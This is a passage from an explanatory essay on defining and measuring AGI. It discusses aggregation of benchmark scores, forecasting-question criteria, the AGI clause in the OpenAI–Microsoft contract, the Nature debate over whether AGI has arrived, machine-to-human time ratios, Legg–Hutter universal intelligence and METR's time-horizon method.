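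These lower figures depend heavily on the constant used to replace zero scores. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth and gets 16% for GPT-5. A constant of 1% would give about 40%, and one trillionth would give about 4%. The constant represents the least competence a test can detect, but nobody has measured that.

Fourati supports the 24% figure by noting that it is closer than 58% to the 10% and 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by chance. The objection to simple averages still stands. Whether a complete lack of one ability should rule out AGI is a question about how to define AGI, and choosing a value of *p* answers it without giving a reason.

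### Compound forecasting questions

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, avoids averages by requiring one system to meet every condition on a list. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarizes the four conditions for "weakly general AI", all of which a typical college-educated person should easily manage:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal;
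- score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, using only the screen and standard controls, after less than the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The question about the "first general AI system" is much harder. *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*, a copy of the question on the forecasting site Manifold, requires only that at least some humans can meet the conditions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine with difficult questions. Given suitable robotic hardware, it must also assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from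 written instructions, a condition that Longterm Wiki also reproduces. Finally, it must average 90% on a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

Both questions require a "unified" system. Matuschak quotes the explanation that it should be able, for example, to talk through its reasoning on a test question. This is meant to prevent developers from passing with a bundle of separate programs. A developer could still meet the requirement by training one model specifically on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the Atari game. That model could discuss its answers but would have gained no breadth beyond the listed tasks.

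The two forecasting questions set unusually precise conditions, which forecasters need, but this precision does not make the conditions a good definition of AGI. Machines beat the Winograd schemas years ago, and the schemas' designers no longer regard success as proof of common sense. The date for "weakly general AI" could depend on whether anyone tests a leading model on a 1984 video game. The harder question requires robotic skill, which Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues both leave out of AGI. A forecast date from either question is the date its conditions are expected to be met, but people who quote it as the expected arrival of AGI often omit the conditions.

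### The provision in the OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

Microsoft invested in OpenAI early and received rights to its technology and a share of its revenue. For years, a declaration of AGI could have changed those rights, and according to Fortune, only OpenAI could make one. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely based on one high-performing model. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that the two companies had considered defining AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. The researchers reject such financial tests because a narrow product like the iPhone can also earn billions.

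In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Under the terms OpenAI published, Microsoft's rights to models and products ran through 2032, whether or not anyone had declared AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were still unchanged in February 2026, according to a joint statement quoted in Willison (2026).

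The companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026, and OpenAI (2026) summarized the new terms without mentioning AGI. Microsoft keeps its license to models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, and these payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

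Willison, a software developer who follows the companies closely, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, both read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. This is the natural reading for the payments, and the change removes the clearest case in which a declaration of AGI would have moved money between the two companies. The summary does not mention the expert panel or the rights to research methods, so it is unclear whether a declaration could still affect those. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that a new statement of principles from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that same month also put less emphasis on AGI than the Charter had.

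### The dispute in *Nature*

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a comment in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, quotes the main steps of their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Chen and his colleagues define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but hold that we can recognize clear cases without one, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

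One argument for saying that language models have general intelligence is that denying it would mean holding them to a standard we don't apply to people. We infer that other people understand from what they say and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads or relying on any single test. According to this argument, language models now converse well enough to pass the Turing test and match experts in some fields, which is more than we ask of most people.

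Chen and his co-authors answer several objections by analogy. Some critics object that models need far more data than children do. The co-authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. Others say that intelligence requires a body, and the co-authors reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it could communicate only by radio. A commenter on Daily Nous extends this reasoning to memory by comparing language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who struggle to form new memories. If these patients still have general intelligence, a score of zero for memory storage is not enough to rule it out.

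In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that success on tests is not general intelligence, because very different processes can produce the same answers. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons succeeded with new photographs too, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent study, language models often agreed with human judges about how reliable a news source was, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident verdicts.

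They also accuse Chen and his co-authors of redefining AGI, which they say historically meant flexible competence in new situations. But the definition in *Nature* is close to the one Legg and Goertzel popularized, so both sides can claim an old meaning of the term.

Their economic evidence is weaker still. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. Firms can be slow to adopt a capable system for reasons unrelated to its intelligence. The cited studies on how much of a job AI can do also date from 2023.

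The two sides agree on most of what the models can do, but disagree about whether the same behavior supports the same conclusion in a machine as in a person. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, argues that it does not, because when a person answers well, we have the further evidence that a human brain produced the answers.

This need not be prejudice, because under Bayes' rule the same standard applied to the same result can lead to different conclusions when the starting beliefs differ. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the company's examination, that 95% of generally intelligent systems and 30% of others would pass a test. An observer who is 99% sure that a person is generally intelligent becomes 99.7% sure after the person passes. An observer who gives an unfamiliar machine a 10% chance of being generally intelligent raises that to only 26% after the machine passes.

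Chen and his co-authors could answer that evidence from many different tests should eventually outweigh a low initial probability that a system has general intelligence. That is right if few systems without general intelligence could pass all the tests. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny this, saying that companies train models on the tests. More evidence can settle that disagreement, and good results on unfamiliar tasks since February have helped Chen's side. But better answers will not persuade someone who, like Maudlin, thinks that intelligence depends on the process behind them.

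### What Brockman and Huang claimed

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the news conference, its president, Greg Brockman, said he thinks people looking back in a couple of years will say AGI was created "about this time". He added, "I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He was tentatively predicting a later judgment and did not say that Astra met the Charter's definition. Business Standard notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips many of these systems run on, had gone further in March, when he said he thought AGI had effectively already arrived.

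OpenAI's evidence at the launch was a set of benchmark results, most prominently ARC-AGI-3. The tests of office work are more relevant to the Charter's definition. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, up from 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business procedures that involve several applications.

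Independent results were mixed. Live Science reports that Astra did no better than Sol on Artificial Analysis's overall index. Astra also fell in the rankings on a test of tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI also changed some of its own figures after launch, cutting Astra's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0% and then restoring the original number.

### Three verdicts on Astra

Applied to Astra, the Charter, the grid and the battery give different answers:

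| Definition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Not shown | Weak results on multi-step office work |
| Levels grid | At least Emerging AGI, possibly Competent | Broad ability, but no agreed list of tasks |
| Ten-ability battery | Almost certainly not AGI | Requires full marks on every ability |

Whether Astra meets the Charter's threshold depends on how it compares with people, and the benchmark scores do not include that comparison. Astra fails nearly 60% of the tasks on AutomationBench, but this does not show that it performs worse than people, who might fail many of them too. If physical work counts, Astra is much further from the threshold because it has no body.

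On the grid, Astra clearly qualifies as an Emerging AGI, as ChatGPT did in 2023. Whether it qualifies as Competent depends on which tasks are tested. It finished most ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer actions than people needed, but did much worse than people on a test of visual common sense. A tester would probably rate it Competent or higher using mostly mathematics, coding and logic games, but might rate it only Emerging using mostly visual and social tasks.

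Hendrycks and colleagues seem not to have scored Astra on their battery, and in August 2026 their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A system needs full marks to count as AGI, and Astra would probably lose points for its visual errors alone. The adapter that helped it with ARC-AGI-3 summarizes what has happened in the current game, which Hendrycks and colleagues would probably treat as a workaround rather than long-term memory. Even if Astra earned every other point, a zero for memory storage would leave it at 90%. If it then gained reliable memory across weeks of use, it would be AGI by the battery, but to meet the Charter's definition it would also have to become better than people at most paid work.

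## Ratios of machine to human completion time

Most of the scores described so far take little account of how long a system works. ARC-AGI-3 counts a player's actions but not the time between them, and the ten-ability battery gives speed only a tenth of its points. Users, though, often talk about time, saying for example that a model drafted in two minutes what would have taken them all morning. One could measure this by dividing the machine's completion time by a person's on each of many tasks, and treat the combined result as a measure of general ability. This time ratio is below 1 when the machine is faster. It differs from the 50% time horizon, which uses human time only to grade task difficulty and ignores how long the machine takes.

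### The Turing Ratio

An earlier, broader version of this idea is the Turing Ratio, which Masum, Christensen and Oppacher presented in 2002 and published in *The Turing Ratio* (2003). They thought that Turing's test had limited use for systems that perform far below or far above human level. A judge could easily tell either a hopeless chess program or an unbeatable one from a person, so both would fail the test. The Turing Ratio instead compares human and algorithmic performance on a task, and it can still be used when the algorithm outperforms humans.

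The examples come from games, where levels of talent are derived from pairwise comparisons. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), a survey by the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, likens the method to international chess ratings. On the chess scale, a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91% against the weaker player. If the best human is rated 2,850, a program that scores 91% against that player gets 3,250, and a second program that scores 91% against the first gets 3,650, although no person plays well enough to test it.

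These ratings are not ratios of completion times, since a better chess player doesn't necessarily finish a game sooner. The Turing Ratio is a framework for comparing performance, and the time ratio is one narrow way to apply it.

Masum and colleagues also proposed "task breadth", which was meant to weight each Turing Ratio by how frequent and important its task is. A program that excelled only at chess would gain little, because few people need chess played for them. According to Legg and Hutter, Masum's group looked for tasks that measure important abilities, allow several quite different strategies, and stay relevant and reproducible for a long time. The group acknowledged that choosing the tasks and quantifying their breadth and importance was an open problem. Legg and Hutter considered this one of the central problems of any intelligence test and called the method incomplete without a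 solution.

### What to time

The time ratio for one task is *R* = *t*(machine) / *t*(human), and each time depends on several choices. Suppose a model translates a ten-page contract in 2 minutes. A professional translator needs 300 minutes and a bilingual student needs 600. A lawyer takes 60 minutes to check any of these translations.

| Comparison | Machine | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the model, against the student | 2 min | 600 min | 0.003 |
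| One copy, against the professional | 2 min | 300 min | 0.007 |
| Ten copies with a page each, against the professional | 0.2 min | 300 min | 0.0007 |
| One copy plus the lawyer's check, against the professional | 62 min | 300 min | 0.21 |
| The same, with both translations checked | 62 min | 360 min | 0.17 |

The largest ratio is about 300 times the smallest, though the model is the same in every row. The ten copies finish sooner but use the same 2 minutes of machine time in total, and ten translators could also divide the work. Dividing the work helps only if the parts are independent, so ten copies can't finish a negotiation ten times sooner if each offer depends on the last reply.

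The comparison in the table is also valid only if the translations are equally good. If a manager only wants to know whether to reject the contract, the professional might produce a rough version in 30 minutes, and the ratio would be 0.07 instead of 0.007. Testers therefore need to set the required quality before they time anyone. They also need to report the hardware, because the same model can take half as long on a faster machine.

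Preparation is harder to account for. The translator's 300 minutes exclude years of learning a language, and the model's 2 minutes exclude its training. Excluding both makes sense when comparing how fast they work once trained, but the ratio then doesn't measure how efficiently either learned, which was Chollet's concern. Masum and colleagues had a separate measure, "intelligence amplification", for the computational benefit relative to what people invested, including hardware and programmers' time.

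### Averaging the ratios

Suppose a machine takes a tenth of the human time on one task and ten times the human time on another. The ratios of machine to human time are 0.1 and 10, and their ordinary average is 5.05, so the machine seems about five times slower than the person. If we divide human time by machine time instead, the ratios become 10 and 0.1. The average is still 5.05, but now the machine seems about five times faster.

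The geometric mean avoids this contradiction. For *n* tasks it is (*R*₁ × *R*₂ × … × *R*ₙ)^(1/*n*). Here it is √(0.1 × 10) = 1, whichever time is the denominator. The long-running SPEC benchmarks for computer processors average speed ratios this way.

Another method is to add up the times before dividing. If the machine takes 1 minute on the first task and 10 on the second, and the person takes 10 and 1, both need 11 minutes in total and the ratio is 1. If the second task instead takes the machine 100 minutes and the person 10, the totals are 101 and 20 and the ratio is 5.05, even though the ratio for each task is the same as before. Totals are the right choice for someone who has exactly these tasks to complete, but the longest tasks have the most influence on the ratio.

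The geometric mean has the opposite fault of letting one trivial task outweigh many others. If a machine takes twice as long as a person on nine tasks and a millionth of the time on a tenth, a long multiplication, the geometric mean of the ratios is (2⁹ × 10⁻⁶)^(1/10), or about 0.47. By this measure the machine is about twice as fast as a person, although it is slower at everything except multiplication. The median ratio is 2, which describes this machine better. But the median can hide failures, because it would still be 2 if the machine could not do four of the nine slow tasks at all.

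### Failures and checking

A task that the machine never completes has no finite completion time. Suppose a machine does six of ten tasks in a tenth of the human time and fails the other four. Leaving out the failures gives a geometric mean ratio of 0.1, the same as for a machine that completes all ten at that speed. Counting each failure as ten times the human time gives 0.63, and counting it as a thousand times gives 4.0. Whether the machine is rated faster or slower than a person depends on the penalty the tester chooses.

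A more realistic method is to have a person do the tasks the machine fails. If each of the ten tasks takes a person one unit of time and every machine attempt takes 0.1 units, the six successes take 0.1 units each and the four failures take 1.1 units each. The total is 5 units instead of 10, a ratio of 0.5. This is a fair estimate of the time saved, provided that failures are obvious, but a poor measure of the machine's ability. Even a machine that failed every task would get a ratio of 1.1, because a person would have done all the work.

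Somebody usually has to check whether the machine succeeded. Let *a* be the time for one attempt, *c* the time to check it and *p* the chance of success. If attempts are independent and the checker makes no mistakes, the machine needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed, so the expected completion time is (*a* + *c*)/*p*.

If an attempt takes 5 minutes, succeeds half the time and needs 20 minutes of checking, the expected time to complete the task is 25/0.5 = 50 minutes. If a person takes 60 minutes, the ratio is 0.83, compared with 0.08 for a single unchecked attempt. If the success rate fell below about 42%, using the machine would take longer than doing the task by hand. With instant automatic checking, the expected time would be only 10 minutes and the ratio 0.17. Tasks such as writing a proof that a computer can verify therefore tend to have much lower ratios than tasks that an expert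 must check.

The assumption that attempts are independent can also be wrong. A 50% success rate may mean that the machine always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the other half, in which case retrying is useless. If a person takes over after the first failed check, the expected time is 25 + 0.5 × 60 = 55 minutes, and the ratio is 0.92. To tell the two cases apart, testers have to run each task several times and report the results for each task separately.

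### Measured machine times

GDPval is a set of professional tasks that OpenAI introduced in 2025. The tasks come from 44 occupations and took experts about seven hours on average. OpenAI reported that leading models completed them roughly 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply, a time ratio of about 0.01. It cautioned that these figures count only the model's running time and the price of using it, and leave out human oversight, revision and the work of putting the result to use.

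Those omissions could account for nearly all of the time. A model that takes a hundredth of a human's seven hours finishes in about 4 minutes. If an expert needed an hour to check each result and half the results were usable, the expected time per usable result would be 64/0.5 = 128 minutes, or 0.30 of the human time. Making the model answer instantly would only reduce this to 120 minutes.

In *OSWorld-Human* (2025), by contrast, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang found that models operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard could take tens of minutes over tasks that people typically finish in a few. Most of the delay came from calls to the model for planning and reflection, and even the most successful systems took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. Current systems may be much faster. But a language model could evidently be far faster than people at producing a document and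 far slower at clicking through a menu, so a suite's average ratio would depend on how many tasks of each kind it contained.

RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024, shows that a single task can have more than one ratio. It consists of seven problems in machine-learning research, such as making a piece of code run faster. The problems have no definite end point, so each solution gets a score. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and compared them with AI agents under several time budgets. A budget could cover several attempts, and only the best one counted.

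| Total time for each problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best AI agent |

The agents could generate and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but the experts gained more from extra time. The agents would have reached a low target score first, but with a high enough target, the experts would have been faster or the agents would never have reached it. These results describe models from 2024, and newer models may well stay ahead for longer. The results still show that a time ratio has a definite value only at a stated level of quality.

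### Speed and power

A pocket calculator has a tiny time ratio on sums, but a broad suite of tasks would show how little else it can do. A broad suite does not correct for hardware speed, however. If a developer moves a model to chips that run it twice as fast, every ratio that counts only machine time falls by half, and so does their geometric mean, even though the model can't do any new tasks. The time ratio therefore lacks discriminant validity as a measure of ability, because it responds just as strongly to hardware speed.

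Psychologists faced a similar choice early on. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter recount that Francis Galton's early tests focused on things like reaction times and physical coordination. Alfred Binet's 1905 test instead used 30 short tasks related to everyday problems, such as counting coins and defining words, and it predicted children's school performance well. Testers have since distinguished speed tests, which measure how many easy items a person finishes, from power tests, which measure how far a person gets through increasingly difficult items when time is not the main obstacle.

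Hernández-Orallo and the computer scientist David Dowe note in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010) that psychologists usually put intelligence tests in the second group, called "potential tests", because many hard problems seem out of reach for a dull test-taker even with unlimited time. The separation is imperfect in practice, because ordinary IQ tests have a time limit, and researchers still dispute how closely perceptual speed is related to intelligence.

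Legg and Hutter take the strictest view and leave speed out of their definition of intelligence. Adding a limit on resources, they write, is "either superfluous, or wrong". The limit is superfluous if every real system has limited resources anyway, and wrong if someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, because the machines built with it would not become unintelligent for using more resources. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. They value efficiency as a separate quantity, the amount of intelligence per unit of computation.

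Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that a definition without time makes intelligence too easy to build, because a program that tried every possibility could count as intelligent even if it took far too long to act. They also think a system that quickly finds a reasonable action and improves it when given more time is more adaptable than one that produces nothing useful for a long time. Deep Blue illustrates their first point. On hardware a thousand times slower, the 18-second search described earlier would take five hours, and the same program would lose every tournament game on time.

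A deadline is a reason to test whether a system finishes a task in time. Finishing even sooner adds convenience or lowers costs, but it doesn't show greater ability. For example, a doctor who takes a week to recognize a heart attack has failed, but recognizing it in two seconds instead of a minute doesn't make a doctor thirty times as good.

The intelligence quotient illustrates another problem with ratios. As Legg and Hutter explain, IQ was originally a child's mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. The formula never worked for adults, because their performance does not keep rising with age. A forty-year-old who performed like a typical twenty-year-old would have had an IQ of 50. Psychologists gave up the quotient and now report how far a person's score is from the average of a comparison group.

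### The case for the time ratio

Despite these problems, a time ratio has advantages that most benchmark scores lack. Time has a true zero, so taking half as long means the same thing for a short task as for a long one. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no true zero, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. The ratio also has no ceiling, so it can distinguish two systems that both get every question right if one needs only a tenth of the time. It also has a clear practical meaning for anyone waiting or paying for the work.

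Testers can keep most of this by reporting completion and speed together. For each multiple of the human time, they give the share of all tasks that the system has completed to the required quality by then. The mathematicians Elizabeth Dolan and Jorge Moré introduced a similar plot, the performance profile, in 2002 to compare optimization software. In the invented example below, the third system is the same model as the second, running on chips ten times as fast.

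| Time allowed, as a multiple of human time | Calculator | Model | Same model, faster chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 60% | 75% |
| 1 | 2% | 75% | 80% |
| 10 | 2% | 80% | 80% |
| No limit | 2% | 80% | 80% |

Failed tasks are not counted here, so they need no invented penalty. The calculator's narrow range of abilities is still visible despite its speed. Faster chips raise most of the percentages but leave the last row unchanged. The rise from 75% to 80% at human speed would matter to someone with a deadline.

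The last row of the table is its best evidence of general ability, and it is an ordinary pass rate that does not measure time. Completion times become most informative once systems pass nearly every task. Two systems that each complete 99% of a broad and difficult suite might differ greatly in usefulness because one is a hundred times faster. Before systems reach that level, averaging the ratios mixes how much a system can do with how fast it does it.

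### Which tasks should count most

Reporting speed and completion separately doesn't settle how much each task should count, a problem Masum and colleagues acknowledged. They proposed weighting tasks by frequency and importance, which reflects what people need done. This is practical, but the weights change whenever the economy does. A task's frequency also falls if people stop doing it because machines have taken it over.

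Legg and Hutter wanted weights that did not depend on human affairs. They imagine an agent, meaning any person, animal or program that chooses actions, interacting with an environment that returns observations and rewards. An environment can be a game, a puzzle or a whole job. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed and the player keeps them after correctly guessing the number of heads. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

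Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 32 times as much as one that takes 15.

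The weights reflect Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter regard this preference as part of intelligence, and their weights give higher scores to agents that have it. The weights also give narrow skill almost no value. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score below a very basic learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, because the latter would gain something in a great many environments.

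Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Chollet's measure. Complexity also depends on the reference programming language, so changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe add that the weights are far too steep. They estimate that about 16 of the simplest environments would carry roughly 95% of the total weight, so an agent that solved hard problems but was careless with trivial ones would score badly.

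Hernández-Orallo had used complexity more practically in an earlier test, the C-test, which asks for the next letter in a series. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14 and continues with d. The test's measure of complexity counts a program's running time as well as its length, which makes it computable. People's results correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But other researchers then showed that fairly simple specialized programs could do reasonably well on typical IQ questions, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accepted that the C-test could not be a universal test.

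Their proposed successor, the anytime test, is meant to work for any examinee, from an animal to a future machine, however fast or slow. It starts with very simple environments and very little time in each, then increases both the complexity and the time. It adapts to the examinee's level, so it doesn't have to spend most of its time on trivial problems. The examiner can stop at any point and get an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

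When a test includes time, an agent's speed can distort its score. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1, random play averages 0, and the score is the total reward earned in a minute. A fast but unskilled agent that averages 0.01 per action and acts 1,000 times a second would score 600. A skilled agent that averages 0.9 and acts once a second would score 54. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, who tried to include time in their test, therefore average the reward over actions instead of adding it up.

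Averaging creates another loophole, because an agent can act at random until it gets lucky and then stop. To close it, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe count fewer of an agent's actions when it stops early. If an agent makes all its moves in the first 30 seconds of a 60-second session, only the first half of them count. Suppose it makes 20 moves and averages a reward of −0.2 on the first ten and 0.4 on the last ten. The plain average is 0.1, but the rule gives a score of −0.2. Time therefore limits what the agent can do and how much of its record counts, but the test does not reward speed itself.

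None of these researchers proposed applying the weights to time ratios, but an invented example shows how much the weights can matter if someone does. Suppose a machine has a ratio of 0.001 for adding a column of figures, 0.1 for drafting a routine letter and 10 for settling a building dispute. The second set of weights below is each task's assumed share of people's working time, a rough stand-in for frequency and importance. The third is based on assumed complexities of 1, 3 and 5 bits.

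| Task | Equal weights | By working time | By simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding figures | 33% | 5% | 76% |
| Drafting a letter | 33% | 25% | 19% |
| Settling a dispute | 33% | 70% | 5% |
| Weighted geometric mean of the ratios | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.004 |

The same machine takes twice as long as people under one set of weights and is more than 250 times faster than people under another. More accurate timing would not settle which set is right, because choosing the weights means deciding what "general" means. Someone who defines AGI by economically valuable work, as OpenAI's Charter does, has good reason to weight tasks by how much they matter to people. They would then have to measure how much each task matters across a representative set, including tasks the machine cannot finish.

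## Human completion time as a scale of difficulty

A time ratio mixes how fast a machine works with how much it can do. METR's 50% time horizon avoids this by using only human time, grading a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

### How METR calculates a horizon

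METR first has skilled people attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software and take them from a few seconds to about 30 hours. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the task's human time. For tasks with no successful attempt, METR uses an estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the human times came from experts' judgment.

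METR then runs each model on the tasks, usually several times per task, and records whether each run succeeds. For each model, it fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human completion time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The model's horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

Suppose a model completes 70% of the tasks that take people one hour and 30% of those that take them 16 hours. METR measures human time on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as an equal step. Four hours is two doublings from one hour and two from 16, so the curve crosses 50% at four hours. In general,

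*P* = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)),

where *P* is the chance of success, *h* is the horizon, *t* is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In this example, β is about 0.42.

This is the item-response formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with log₂ *h* as the ability and log₂ *t* as the difficulty. But METR bases difficulty on how long people take instead of on the models' scores, so its results are in minutes and hours, which explains much of their appeal.

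The formula does not include the model's running time. A model with a 16-hour horizon might take 20 minutes or three days to finish a task that takes a person 16 hours, and its horizon would be the same if it succeeded equally often. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against mistaking the horizon for continuous running time. Faster chips don't change the horizon unless a time limit had been cutting runs short.

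Human time is an imperfect guide to difficulty even for people. Copying out a long table takes hours without being hard, while one person may solve a riddle in ten seconds and another may never solve it. The method works only if models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian find that this relation is strong across METR's software tasks as a whole, though METR found it weak for questions about videos.

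### Success on shorter and longer tasks

A model can fail tasks shorter than its horizon and complete some longer ones, though people often quote the horizon as if it were a strict cutoff. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite, but only 27 minutes for an 80% success rate.

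These two figures determine β. The logistic function σ reaches 0.8 when its argument is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The ratio 289/27 is 10.7, or 3.42 doublings, so β = 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41. An eight-hour (480-minute) task is 0.73 doublings beyond the horizon, so Claude Opus 4.5 should complete it with probability σ(−0.41 × 0.73), or about 43%. Each doubling of the human time cuts the odds of success by a third, so success declines slowly over a very wide range of task lengths.

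The Decoder notes that the 27 minutes was about the same as for older models, and suggests that Opus 4.5 mainly improved on longer tasks. But as METR (2026) explains in a January post on the method's limitations, the same two numbers, *h* and β, determine the whole curve, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. If a model improves only on very hard tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall.

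For example, suppose a new version of Opus 4.5 did better on the longest tasks and no worse on the rest, and the fit gave a 50% horizon of 350 minutes with a β of 0.35. Its 80% horizon would drop from 27 minutes to about 22. METR says a more flexible curve would be better, but it wanted a method that people could understand easily, and it added the 80% figure as something of an afterthought.

### What "half the time" means

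A 50% success rate could reflect an even chance on every task or reliable success on only half of them. METR's repeated runs suggest something closer to the second. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs on the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if each run's outcome depended only on the fitted curve.

A second attempt at a failed task is therefore less likely to succeed than the 50% figure suggests. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that repeated runs, unlike horizon curves, can establish how the risk of failure changes as a model works through a task. It uses METR's two public sets of results, with 41,629 runs on 170 tasks and 24,008 runs on 228 tasks.

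The choice of curve also has large effects far from the horizon. One simple alternative assumes that the model runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work. Its chance of success is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), so it falls to 50% at the horizon, 25% at twice the horizon and 12.5% at three times. Applied to Opus 4.5's 289 minutes, the two assumptions give:

| Human time for the task | METR's logistic curve | Constant risk |
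|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared curves of these two kinds on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. Both gave similar rankings of models and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The study calls the logistic curve convenient but says it does not explain how a model's reasoning breaks down. A horizon is therefore a fair summary of the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, but not of how well it does on tasks ten times longer.

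### Doubling times and new suites

To find a trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold, which is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it doubled every 3.4 months. The estimated doubling time depends on the starting date, even when the line is fitted to many models instead of two.

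Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR replaced the original suite of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228. METR (2026) did not retest the oldest models, but combined their old estimates with new ones for later models and found a similar doubling time of 196 days. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days. The new suite also changed the estimates for individual models, raising Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 minutes to 320.

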